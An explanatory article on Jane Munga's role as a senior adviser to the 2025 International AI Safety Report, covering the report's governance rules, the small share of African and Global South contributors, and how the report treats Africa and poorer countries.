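# Jane Munga as Senior Adviser to the 2025 International AI Safety Report

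## The report, Jane Munga and the job of senior adviser

Jane Munga is a researcher on African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. She is one of the 32 senior advisers to the first *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. The UK government published the report on 29 January 2025. Her entry in the list of contributors to Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, reads "Jane Munga, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace". Under rules from a year earlier, senior advisers shared the credit for the report but had almost no formal power over it.

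### Origin and scope of the report

The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable systems. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute handled the administration. In a press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government dropped the working title "State of the Science", presented a panel of government nominees and announced guiding principles inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

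The Interim Report came out in May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul. The plan was to finish the full version by the end of that year. The writers stopped work on 5 December, and the report appeared some weeks later, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

Bengio writes in his foreword that 96 experts contributed to the 2025 report, which matches the list of names: the Chair, 33 panel members, 30 people on the writing side and 32 senior advisers. The UK government's official web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the report's abstract both give the number as 100, probably due to rounding.

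The report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition includes a chatbot that writes computer code and answers questions about chemistry, but excludes facial recognition tools and the algorithms that recommend videos. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists this omission among the project's limitations, because such tools already have large effects on societies. The report examines what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce them. It does not attempt a full account of AI's benefits or recommend policies. Munga, whose own field is policy, could therefore urge the writers to cover a problem or use better evidence on it, but the text could not include proposals for what governments should do about it.

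The report uses the category of low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), which is based on national income per person. "Global South" is a looser term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. It has no official membership, so any count of contributors from the Global South depends on which countries it includes.

### Munga's career

Munga came to the report from government and policy research. She was an adviser in the office of Kenya's Cabinet Secretary for Information Communication and Technology, according to *Jane Munga*, her author page at Just Security, an online journal of law and security. In that office, she worked as an economic expert on national and regional digital policy, according to her Carnegie Endowment staff biography, also titled *Jane Munga*. She holds a doctorate in political science and master's degrees in economics and management, all from the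 University of Alabama.

Munga is a fellow in the Carnegie Endowment's Africa Program and leads its Africa Technology Policy Tracker, a collection of African countries' laws, policies and regulations on the digital economy and AI. She also sits on an international advisory body on submarine cable resilience, set up by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the cable industry's protection committee. Carnegie, her employer, describes her work on cables and on the AI report together as "foregrounding African priorities in global digital governance", but gives no example there of anything she changed in the report.

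### The rules for advisers and panel members

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published on 1 February 2024, sets out the project's rules and formally describes the job. The Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. He appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and the senior advisers, whose role is "to provide direction, advice, and support to the writing group". The only criteria for choosing the advisers are the project's general principles, which include a breadth of views and, where relevant, a diversity of backgrounds. The project publishes the advisers' names, and the advisers share credit for the report with the writers.

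Unlike the senior advisers, members of the Expert Advisory Panel are nominated by governments and international bodies. For the 2025 report, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member. Panel members advise the Chair and comment on drafts, while senior advisers help the writers. The panel's membership notice, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, also lists promoting the findings in their own countries as one of their duties. Kenya's nominee for the 2025 report was Nusu Mwamanzi of the ministry for ICT and the digital economy. Munga had once advised the minister in charge of that field, but Bengio appointed her to the report and she did not speak for Kenya.

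The difference is clearest when someone objects to a sentence. In a hypothetical case, a draft includes a forecast that AI will put many people in poorer countries out of work, and one expert thinks the evidence is too weak.

If the expert sits on the panel, she raises the objection at a panel meeting. The panel should meet at least twice for each report. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus, and if they fail, Bengio decides. The panel then receives a near-final version. A member who still disagrees can ask to have her view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

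*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the Interim Report (Bengio, 2024), includes two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, under the heading "Differing views". In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative" and could leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken its effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes. He also asked that they address human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission.

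If the expert is a senior adviser, she can take her objection to the writers, who may rewrite the forecast or leave it alone. If they leave it, she can take the objection to Bengio, but no rule requires him to seek consensus among the advisers, send them the near-final version or print their dissent. The reports should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, so the writers might add that some researchers doubt the forecast. Her name would appear only in the list of contributors, which would give her a share of the credit for a forecast she had opposed.

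Formal rights are a poor measure of influence, because an adviser who talks to the writers early may change a sentence before any panel member has read it. In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio wrote that he had restricted input to the writers, the senior advisers and some outside experts on particular sections. He also named the advisers alongside the writing team as people for whom full coverage of the risks had been a top priority. This suggests that the advisers had real involvement in the drafting. But this kind of influence leaves no public trace, so any senior adviser's effect on the Interim Report is much harder to establish than Seoighe's opinion of it.

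Pouget and colleagues criticised the concentration of authority in the Chair. They wrote that the UK set the procedures alone and gave Bengio full editorial control, in a process that involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich. According to the UK government, the Chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts may be true, since ministers published the rules on the day they presented the panel, and the members could have agreed to a text that officials had already drafted. Carnegie, Munga's employer, published the critics' paper, and two of the critics worked on the report itself: Kwan Yee Ng belonged to its writing group, and Claire Dennis, a joint first author of the paper, is listed in the 2025 report's secretariat. The critics granted that such compromises were inevitable in a project so new and urgent. The alternative can also be slow. At the IPCC, where representatives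 of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, a report usually takes five to seven years.

### Later changes and the work in practice

The February 2024 rules applied only to the Interim Report and the 2025 report, and the project was supposed to review and update them before any further edition. It is doubtful that a revision gave senior advisers a right of dissent. The rules appear in a UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), and the only change logged there up to 4 July 2025 is a new list of panel members.

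In the second edition of the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that outside specialists review early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider all this feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". The advisers look more like reviewers here than like the guides described in the 2024 rules, though the wording may have changed more than the practice. The process now gives them a full draft, which the earlier rules promised only to the panel. The description includes no procedure for recording an adviser's disagreement.

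The post's workload is hard to judge. The 2024 rules set a minimum number of meetings for the panel but not for senior advisers, and they do not cover hours or pay. Participants have added little. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, a Princeton University article, Ali quoted Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, at some length on the report and on the section about open models that he had led. Ali wrote only that Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten, the two Princeton professors who were senior advisers, had contributed.

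Carnegie was also one of 19 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2025 report. The acknowledgements list Carnegie without naming any individuals, so they don't show whether Munga took part in that review as well.

### Dates of service, the disclaimer and the Carnegie byline

Munga was not among the 26 senior advisers listed in the Interim Report of May 2024. She was one of seven new names on the January 2025 list of 32, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The lists don't give appointment dates, but if she advised on the text before the writing closed, she must have started between May and early December 2024. In the Interim Report, Bengio had said he wanted the next edition to cover the global "AI divide", the unequal spread of AI's benefits between countries, in more detail. An expert on African technology policy would have been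 a natural choice for that purpose, but Bengio gave no public reason for appointing her.

A listed adviser may no longer be serving. The Interim Report and the 2025 report both note that Pascale Fung contributed before she took up a post at Meta. Munga's entry has no such note in any edition. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter supplement on safeguards and risk management published in November 2025, lists her among 23 senior advisers. The 2026 report, published on 3 February 2026, lists her among 24. Nine of the 32 advisers listed in January 2025 had left the list by then.

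None of these listings means that Munga endorses the contents. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 report, the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. This includes Bengio, the Chair, although he has ultimate responsibility for the report. The wording is slightly softer from the November 2025 Key Update onwards, where the text "does not necessarily represent" those views. The report synthesises other people's research, and its contributors openly disagree on several questions, some of them major. A passage on job losses, for example, is therefore not evidence of Munga's views on the subject, which are better sought in her own articles.

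Carnegie's web page for the second edition, Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, seems to give Munga a larger part than the report does. The page carries the byline "By Scott Singer and Jane Munga", but the report's lead writers are Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Singer, a Carnegie fellow who works on AI governance and China, belongs to the writing group, and Munga is a senior adviser. Carnegie doesn't explain the byline. Most likely its website has a standard space for authors, and the staff filled it with the two colleagues who had taken part. Ali likewise grouped Princeton's two advisers with Kapoor, who was a writer, but called all three "contributors", which fits the shared credit in the rules. Because Munga was an adviser, the byline does not justify citing her as an author of the 2026 report.

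## African and Global South contributors to the report

Four of the 96 contributors to the 2025 report were nominated by an African country or worked at an African institution, and eight more came from elsewhere in the Global South. Munga is not counted among the four because her employer is in Washington. Nine of the twelve sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, and none belonged to the writing group.

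### The count by group

These figures come from the list of contributors in Bengio. Panel members count under the country or body that nominated them, and everyone else under the institution beside their name. Two advisers, Olubayo Adekanmbi and Pascale Fung, are listed only with a later job, so they count under their institutions in the Interim Report. "Global South" here means Africa, Latin America and Asia, excluding Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Türkiye and the Gulf states. China, including Hong Kong, has a separate column because it is a leading developer of AI. Adding it would raise the Global South total from 12 to 18.

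| Group | Africa | Latin America | South and South-East Asia | China | Elsewhere or international | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 32 |
| Writers, including the two leads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 78 | 96 |

Governments chose the panel, and 27% of its members are from the Global South. Among the contributors Bengio chose, 9% of the senior advisers and none of the writers are from the Global South.

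The table records employers and nominating governments, which can be a poor guide to what people know. Munga, a former adviser in a Kenyan minister's office, is in the same column as her colleagues from Princeton. So is Chinasa T. Okolo, a member of the writing group who has written on AI governance in Africa and was then at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Counting both would raise the African total to six.

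### The panel and the Bletchley guest list

Three African countries were on the panel. Kenya nominated Nusu Mwamanzi, a ministry official. Nigeria nominated Olubunmi Ajala, a technical adviser to its minister for the digital economy, and Rwanda nominated Crystal Rugege, who runs its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a technology policy institute.

These countries had seats because the UK government's rules of February 2024 reserved the panel for nations that had attended the Bletchley Park summit, plus the UN. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, includes no other African governments, so 52 of the African Union's 55 members had no nominee. The Union was not among the multilateral organisations at the summit and, unlike the EU, had no nominee of its own. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was the only African public body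 on the guest list.

The UK could have been more flexible about this. Chile and Mexico have panel seats although neither was on the list of confirmed governments, and the OECD gained one after the Interim Report. The rules also called for the membership to be reviewed after each AI safety summit. By February 2026 there had been two more summits, and the panel still had the same three African countries.

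Mwamanzi and Ajala worked for the governments that nominated them, which may have made it more awkward for them than for an independent expert to press a point that embarrassed their ministers. Brazil and Chile nominated university academics. Kenya's seat also changed hands. Mary Kerema, a ministry official, held it on an interim basis in May 2024, Mwamanzi held it for the 2025 report, and Kerema was back on the list of Bengio's panel by July 2025. Such turnover makes it harder for a member to follow an argument from one edition to the next.

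### Advisers, writers and outside reviewers

Adekanmbi was the only senior adviser from an African institution. The Interim Report lists him under Data Science Nigeria, and the 2025 report notes that he contributed before he joined the company EqualyzAI. If he stopped advising when he moved, Munga may have been the only serving adviser with an African background or specialism when the report came out.

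Latin America had two advisers, Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. Four others had posts in East Asia when they joined: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Fung at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Alice Oh at KAIST in South Korea. A few advisers, such as Vidushi Marda of AI Collaborative, are listed with organisations that have no obvious home country, so they appear in the table under "elsewhere or international".

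Only two of the writers worked at institutions in the table's four regions: Leila Khalatbari, at the same Hong Kong university as Fung, and Kwan Yee Ng, at Concordia AI in Beijing. But a zero in the African column can be misleading, as Okolo's case shows. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024), she explains that her analysis for the Interim Report covered bias and how poorly AI systems represent non-Western languages and cultures. No similar account links Adekanmbi or Munga to particular subjects in the text.

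The 2025 report also lists its outside reviewers, including 14 companies, in the acknowledgements. One of the companies, Lelapa AI, was co-founded by Vukosi Marivate, a professor of data science at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. The acknowledgements give no country for another reviewer, the Center for Law and Innovation at the Certa Foundation, so it can't safely be counted as African. The reviewers are not among the 96, and no public record shows which of their comments the writers accepted.

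### Changes between editions

In his foreword to the Interim Report, Bengio wrote that it had no doubt missed some perspectives and promised to include more scientific viewpoints in the final version. The final version added seven senior advisers and 13 writers, none of whom were listed under an institution in the Global South. Munga, from Carnegie's Africa Program, was the only obvious addition of African expertise.

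The range of outside reviewers widened more. The Interim Report thanks only five organisations for comments, all based in the UK. The 2025 list includes Lelapa AI and groups from Australia, Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye.

African experts had a smaller part in the core groups of the second edition than in those of the first, but a larger part among the reviewers. Bengio and colleagues still list Munga as a senior adviser but not Adekanmbi, and Okolo is no longer among the writers. The 2026 report has a narrower scope and leaves out bias, one of Okolo's subjects, which may explain her absence. The panel had 29 countries after the United States dropped out. Lelapa AI is no longer a reviewer, but four organisations with African links joined the list: the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute, Digital Umuganda and Qhala. They may have helped the writers a good deal, but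 reviewers see the text after other people have decided what it should cover.

### Criticism of who took part

In the original mandate, published the day after the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government (2023) promised a report that would be "international, independent and inclusive". The later rules softened this to a diversity of backgrounds "where relevant" and set no regional quota, so the report could satisfy them with very few African contributors. One of the report's own writers raised the fair question of whether it was inclusive in any stronger sense.

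In her September 2024 article, Okolo called for an effort to include governments, researchers and civil society advocates from the Global South before the final version of the report. The 2025 report only partly met this request. Its panel added no governments from the region, but Munga joined as a researcher on African policy and the reviewers became more varied.

Two weeks before Okolo's article came out, Pouget and colleagues criticised the process as run mostly by rich countries, but they also partly defended it. They credited the Interim Report with a diverse group of writers from various regions, and they argued that wider participation reduces speed and clarity of purpose. They therefore proposed two reports: a slow one under the UN, with deep involvement from member states, and a fast one by independent scientists, with more global inclusion than the UK had managed.

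A body that needs the approval of nearly 200 governments does face this trade-off. But the trade-off is a weak reason for leaving out the AU, whose single nominee would have added one set of comments to the 33 the secretariat already had to handle. Some alternatives would have been narrower. Pouget and colleagues considered the international network of AI safety institutes as a future host for the report and rated it weak on inclusion. The Bletchley list had three African countries, while *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, an analysis of African AI policy, finds that only one takes part in that network (*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026)).

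Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that inclusion should mean a significant role in starting an initiative, not just a seat on the sidelines or a signature on a finished agreement. By "Global Majority" they mean economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania whose people have been treated as racial minorities. The AI Safety Report does poorly by this standard because the UK set it up and issued the invitations that decided who could sit on the panel. But Bengio credits the panel with helping to shape the Interim Report's scope before it commented on the full draft.

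Other critics address AI safety as a whole. At Brookings' February 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Okolo said that discussion of AI safety often puts Western perspectives and technical risks first. Grace Chege, a researcher at the ILINA Program, which trains African AI safety researchers, suggested that Africans could gain bargaining power by becoming experts in neglected areas such as model testing. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said countries should not need an advanced research facility to join the global discussion. These points bear on the report only indirectly, since none of the speakers mentioned it, although it had come out three weeks earlier and Okolo, who moderated, had helped write it.

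African researchers have also found the report useful despite their limited part in it. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that global AI safety processes have not "meaningfully integrated" African perspectives. They nevertheless organise their survey of African risks around the report's three categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and call the report the field's gold standard. They object mainly to who gets to shape such work. They also found that only 26.8% of the states they measured had taken concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, so many governments may have had no obvious specialist to nominate.

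The report is not unusual in this respect. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites UN figures showing that 118 of the 193 member states took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

### The UN scientific panel as a comparison

A shortage of specialists seems a less convincing explanation given the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate UN body. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026 for three years, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists eight of them under African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is a fifth of the panel, compared with about 4% of the contributors to the 2025 report.

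Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting. The UN page lists members by country, while the report gives employers for everyone except the government nominees. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, works at Princeton. Mennatallah El-Assady, listed under Egypt, is at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, is at Dalhousie University in Canada. Only three of the eight clearly have their main job in Africa: Marivate in Pretoria, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Those three make up 7.5% of the 40 members, which is still well above the report's share but much lower than the fifth listed under African countries.

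The two projects also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its members include Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the report, Hoda Heidari from the 2025 writing group, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's own panel. Neither Munga nor any of the report's other African contributors is a member of the UN panel. Tegawendé Bissyandé, listed under Burkina Faso, is a member, and he co-wrote with Segun and other researchers that Africa had too little influence over AI safety. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) reported that the UN panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026.

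## What the report says about Africa and poorer countries

The 2025 report treats Africa mostly as part of a larger group, low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). Section 2.3.2, four pages on the "global AI R&D divide", explains why these countries rarely build leading AI models and how they come to depend on those that do. The sections on bias and labour markets describe some of the consequences. These three sections mention Africa or an African country only five times: mothers in Malawi, African sign languages, a data centre in Kenya, the cost of infrastructure in Nigeria, and company training programmes in several regions including Africa.

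### The AI R&D divide

The AI R&D divide is the gap between regions in AI research and development. The report attributes it to an unequal spread of computing power, talent, money and infrastructure. The older term "digital divide" refers to unequal access to the internet and other communication technology. A student in Lagos who has internet access and uses a chatbot is still affected by the R&D divide if nobody in Nigeria can afford to train one.

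Cost is the main cause. In November 2024, a top-tier graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that developers use to train AI, cost $20,000 to $30,000. Training a leading model typically took thousands or tens of thousands of them. Ten thousand would have cost $200 million to $300 million, before buildings, electricity or staff. Training costs had been growing two- to threefold a year for eight years, and the report cites a projection of over $1 billion for a state-of-the-art model by 2027. In 2023, 56% of notable general-purpose models came from the US.

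Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model usually adapt an open-weight one, which anyone can download. Most of these models come from countries with strong digital infrastructure. Their training data contains relatively little text in non-Western languages, so they tend to handle the grammar, scripts and tones of those languages less accurately. Copyright and privacy restrictions also limit what researchers can build with them. Many researchers in low- and middle-income countries need partners in better-equipped countries to get computing power and publish in leading venues, and some move there. The writers expect this migration to widen the gap.

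But the divide can change. India's concentration of skilled AI talent has risen by 263% since 2016, according to the report, which offers no comparable African example. The argument also applies only loosely to LMICs as a group, because the World Bank classed China as a middle-income country at the time, yet the report names it with the US as one of the two leaders in AI research.

The Kenyan example is a $1 billion Microsoft initiative that includes a data centre campus. The writers list it with larger and smaller American projects, such as Meta's investment of over $2 billion in Oregon, and conclude that such spending will improve access to computing power but do little to close the divide. Segun and colleagues are more wary of the initiative, which Microsoft announced with the company G42. They worry that foreign-owned cloud services create dependence and may not serve local interests.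 The Nigerian example concerns more basic needs, electricity grids and internet networks, which would cost the country billions of dollars.

The section's summary is more pessimistic about remedies than its evidence. The summary says that attempts to close the divide "have not been successful". The full text says only that there is no evidence that digital skills training helps LMICs produce significant models, and limited evidence on the benefits of AI infrastructure. A new data centre might attract specialists, or go unused because there are too few of them. Researchers also tend to measure output in top journals and conferences that publish in English, so they may miss some of what LMICs produce.

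Producing significant models is also a very demanding test. A programme that trained Kenyan developers to adapt an existing model for local clinics would fail this test even if it helped many patients.

### Ghost work and outsourced jobs

Many people in LMICs help build leading models through what the report calls "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour behind AI systems. They collect, clean and label training data, and some give feedback on a model's answers. A worker might read descriptions of violence all day and label them so that a filter can learn to block similar text.

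The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that this work creates opportunities. But the contracts often provide few benefits or protections, and the jobs are unstable because platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labour. The report also cites research on heavy workloads, erratic hours and post-traumatic stress from graphic material. The passage names no countries, so a reader can't tell how much of the evidence comes from Africa.

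The report's section on labour markets cites an estimate that today's general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Developing economies could still lose a traditional route to growth if companies in rich countries automate work such as customer service or copywriting instead of sending it abroad. AI could also help skilled workers in developing economies compete for remote jobs. In one study, customer service agents who used AI became 14% more productive on average. According to the report, the overall effect on developing economies is unclear.

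Segun and colleagues give African figures for the same concern, though these cover the people and income at risk rather than the jobs already lost. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, and outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. They also report that a chatbot at MTN, the African telecoms company, has affected the number of call centre staff, but don't say by how much.

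### Languages and bias

The report's clearest African example, in its section on bias, is a general-purpose model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which will not work as expected if its developers trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada. The same problem affects whole languages and cultures, because training data is overwhelmingly in English and comes largely from digitised books and websites, which leave out oral traditions. The International AI Safety Report calls new datasets for African sign languages a "modest step" towards wider inclusion.

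Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a widely used test for language models, centres on the US, so a model can score well on it and still perform badly in Malawi. Researchers have also done little work on AI models' biases about tribe and caste, or on how these combine with biases about race and gender.

### The subject in the three editions

The Interim Report covers the "Global AI divide" in about one page, and the 2025 report covers it in about four. The text between the introduction and the conclusion also grew, from roughly 70 pages to roughly 190, so the subject's share rose only from about 1.5% to 2%. The section's title changed to "Global AI R&D divide", which puts the emphasis on who builds AI rather than on who benefits from it. No published record links the longer treatment to Munga.

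The 2026 report focuses more narrowly on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capability. It still covers labour markets but has no separate section on the divide. The unequal spread of AI research does not fit easily within the new scope because it is an existing condition rather than a new danger from more capable models. The 2025 report remains the series' fullest treatment of the subject.

### An African map of the risks

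*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun and colleagues, gives African examples for each of the 2025 report's three categories of risk. Its examples of malicious use include police surveillance, election interference, fraud, terrorist propaganda and the online abuse of women. Its examples of malfunctions include models that perform poorly on African data and medical tools that stop working when the power fails. The systemic risks include lost jobs, water scarcity and electronic waste.

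The table compares some of these risks with the relevant sections of the 2025 report.

| Risk in the African agenda | Treatment in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Fraud and sexual abuse using fake content | Covered, though the population surveys are British |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Covered, though the survey on fears about elections is American |
| Poor performance in African settings | Covered, with the Malawi example |
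| Dependence on foreign AI and computing power | Covered as a general LMIC problem |
| Loss of outsourced jobs | Covered as a general LMIC problem |
| Water use and carbon emissions | Covered as a global problem, without African examples |
| Electronic waste | Not discussed in the environment section |
| Power cuts that interrupt AI tools | Not discussed in the reliability section |
| Police use of facial recognition | Outside the scope, as narrow AI |
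| Autonomous weapons | Explicitly outside the scope |

The evidence for the African examples varies in strength. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own posts about Ghana's presidential election. This is good evidence that the organisation tried to influence voters, but not that it succeeded. Segun and colleagues also write that AI-altered audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. They cite a BBC article on misinformation about academic qualifications, which seems a weak basis for such a serious claim.

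The 2025 report is more cautious about the effects of such campaigns. Bengio and his colleagues cite a review of 99 studies of fake news, of which only eight tried to measure its direct impact. Those studies generally found that false stories circulated within narrow groups of users. The writers warn that this does not prove people are resistant to manipulation. It is even weaker evidence about countries the researchers didn't study.

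Electronic waste is a stronger example of a gap, because the 2025 report's environment section mentions disposal only as a source of carbon emissions. By one estimate, the Agbogbloshie landfill in Accra, Ghana, receives 15,000 tons of electronic waste. Many Africans recycle such waste informally, which endangers their health, and only 11 African countries have national rules on it. These figures cover all electronics, so AI's share is unknown, but AI companies replace their chips often.

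Segun and colleagues also point out that African groups have difficulty running complex automated tests on leading models because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. These groups therefore have to rely on safety tests that other people designed for other places. Section 2.3.2 does not mention this consequence of the R&D divide.

Their five-point plan is partly a response to this. They propose an African AI safety institute with access to advanced computing power, and a system to detect deepfakes and disinformation, with performance tests in more than 25 African languages. They also call for policy based on human rights, public education about AI and an annual African Union forum on AI safety. The 2025 report's writers could have used evidence from such an institute.

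### The assumption of working institutions

Orembo (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, that experts on AI safety look for danger in the wrong place. Orembo's Tech Policy Press article, *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks depend on who uses the system, on whom, and whether the people affected can object. Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy.

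Her examples of deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal. She also cites the UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation has mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still make that mistake in a language nobody had tested.

Orembo argues that many safety proposals assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a strong press. A transparency report can be useful in a country with these institutions because a regulator or journalist can act on it. Where the institutions are weak, a company can publish the same report and face no consequences.

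She criticises the global safety agenda without naming the 2025 report, and the report only partly fits her description. The Malawi example is a deployment risk, and the bias section has a table of problems that can arise at each stage, from data collection to use. The report also makes no policy proposals that could depend on working courts.

The privacy section, however, does rely on the kind of assumption she describes. The report notes that no major AI vendor has reported a high-profile leak of user or commercial information, and treats this as meaningful because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose breaches of personal data. But the absence of reported leaks is only reassuring where that requirement is enforced. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and say that enforcement remains a problem. The inference may still hold for a global company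 that also answers to European regulators, but it is much weaker for a local lender or clinic that uses the company's model.

Not all African researchers put deployment risks first. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a September 2025 webinar on the African agenda, where Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI spoke about an experiment in which he prompted an AI agent called Moremi Bio to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. The results convinced him that such systems could be badly misused. The 2025 report covers this kind of model risk in its section on biological and chemical attacks.

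### The defence of a limited scope

The main reply to these criticisms is that the report's scope was deliberately limited. Bengio's writers chose general-purpose AI because it was advancing fastest and its risks were less well understood. They left military uses to other forums. They considered only evidence published before 5 December 2024, and they preferred sources with clearly explained methods, stated limits and influence on other scientists. Many of the African agenda's examples come from news reports, and both the agenda and Orembo's article appeared after the deadline.

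This is a fair defence against the charge that the writers ignored autonomous weapons. It works less well for police cameras, because the writers allowed themselves to use relevant evidence on narrow AI. They cite racial bias in facial recognition and the automated monitoring of warehouse workers. They could also have cited a good study of police cameras in Uganda, if they had found one.

The report relies on published evidence. Countries with little computing power and few specialists publish fewer studies, so a review of published studies contains less about them. Orembo reports that Costa Rica's science minister told a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026 that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. The writers could not cite research that nobody had done, but they could point out where it was missing. They do this for AI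 adoption outside the US, but not for electronic waste or power cuts.

African governments have done little to fill the gap. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, which draws on speeches, press releases and national strategies, concludes that these governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. The 2025 report leaves out most of those opportunities by design, so it would be of little use to an African minister who wanted to know how AI could help her country's economy.

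## What Munga has said about the report and about AI risk

Munga mentions the AI safety report in two of her own articles, from September 2025 and July 2026, each time in part of a single sentence. She does not assess the report's findings or say that she advised on it in either article. Among AI risks, she worries most that Africa will depend on foreign technology, and that too little internet access, electricity and money will keep Africans from benefiting from AI.

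### The September 2025 article

In *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Munga and Sylvester Quansah, a research analyst in Carnegie's Africa Program, list the International AI Safety Report as an example of international cooperation on AI, alongside a UN advisory body and the series of AI safety summits. They do not discuss the report further. The second edition did not exist yet, so they must mean the 2025 report or the project as a whole.

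Most of the article is about African policy. It reports fifteen national AI strategies and policies, then describes a ministerial dialogue held in Kigali in April 2025 by Carnegie and Smart Africa, an alliance of African countries, organisations and companies.

Participants in Kigali complained that outsiders shape much of Africa's AI, and that imported systems may not suit the continent's needs. According to the article, many global conversations on AI also took place "without consideration of regions like Africa". The article doesn't attribute this statement to anyone, but it appears in an account of what participants said, so it is safer to treat it as their complaint than as Munga's. The statement is also not specifically about the AI safety report, so it would be a mistake to quote it as her verdict on the report.

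Munga and Quansah devote three sentences to safety. Participants wanted AI to advance safely, inclusively and responsibly, with help from legislation, and wanted the African Union to set regional standards for responsible and transparent AI. Munga and Quansah don't say which dangers the standards should cover or who would check that companies followed them. Participants had more to say about ownership. One argued that governments should treat the creation and governance of AI as a matter of sovereignty, because the technology shapes how people live and think.

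The Kigali summit also announced an Africa AI Council, which Munga and Quansah expect to be pivotal in promoting AI initiatives, particularly in governance. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposes more specifically that the Council build the continent's capacity for AI safety, including platforms for evaluating AI systems and "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Brookings brief refers to the 2025 report at the start of its discussion of risks, but Munga and Quansah don't connect the Council to the report.

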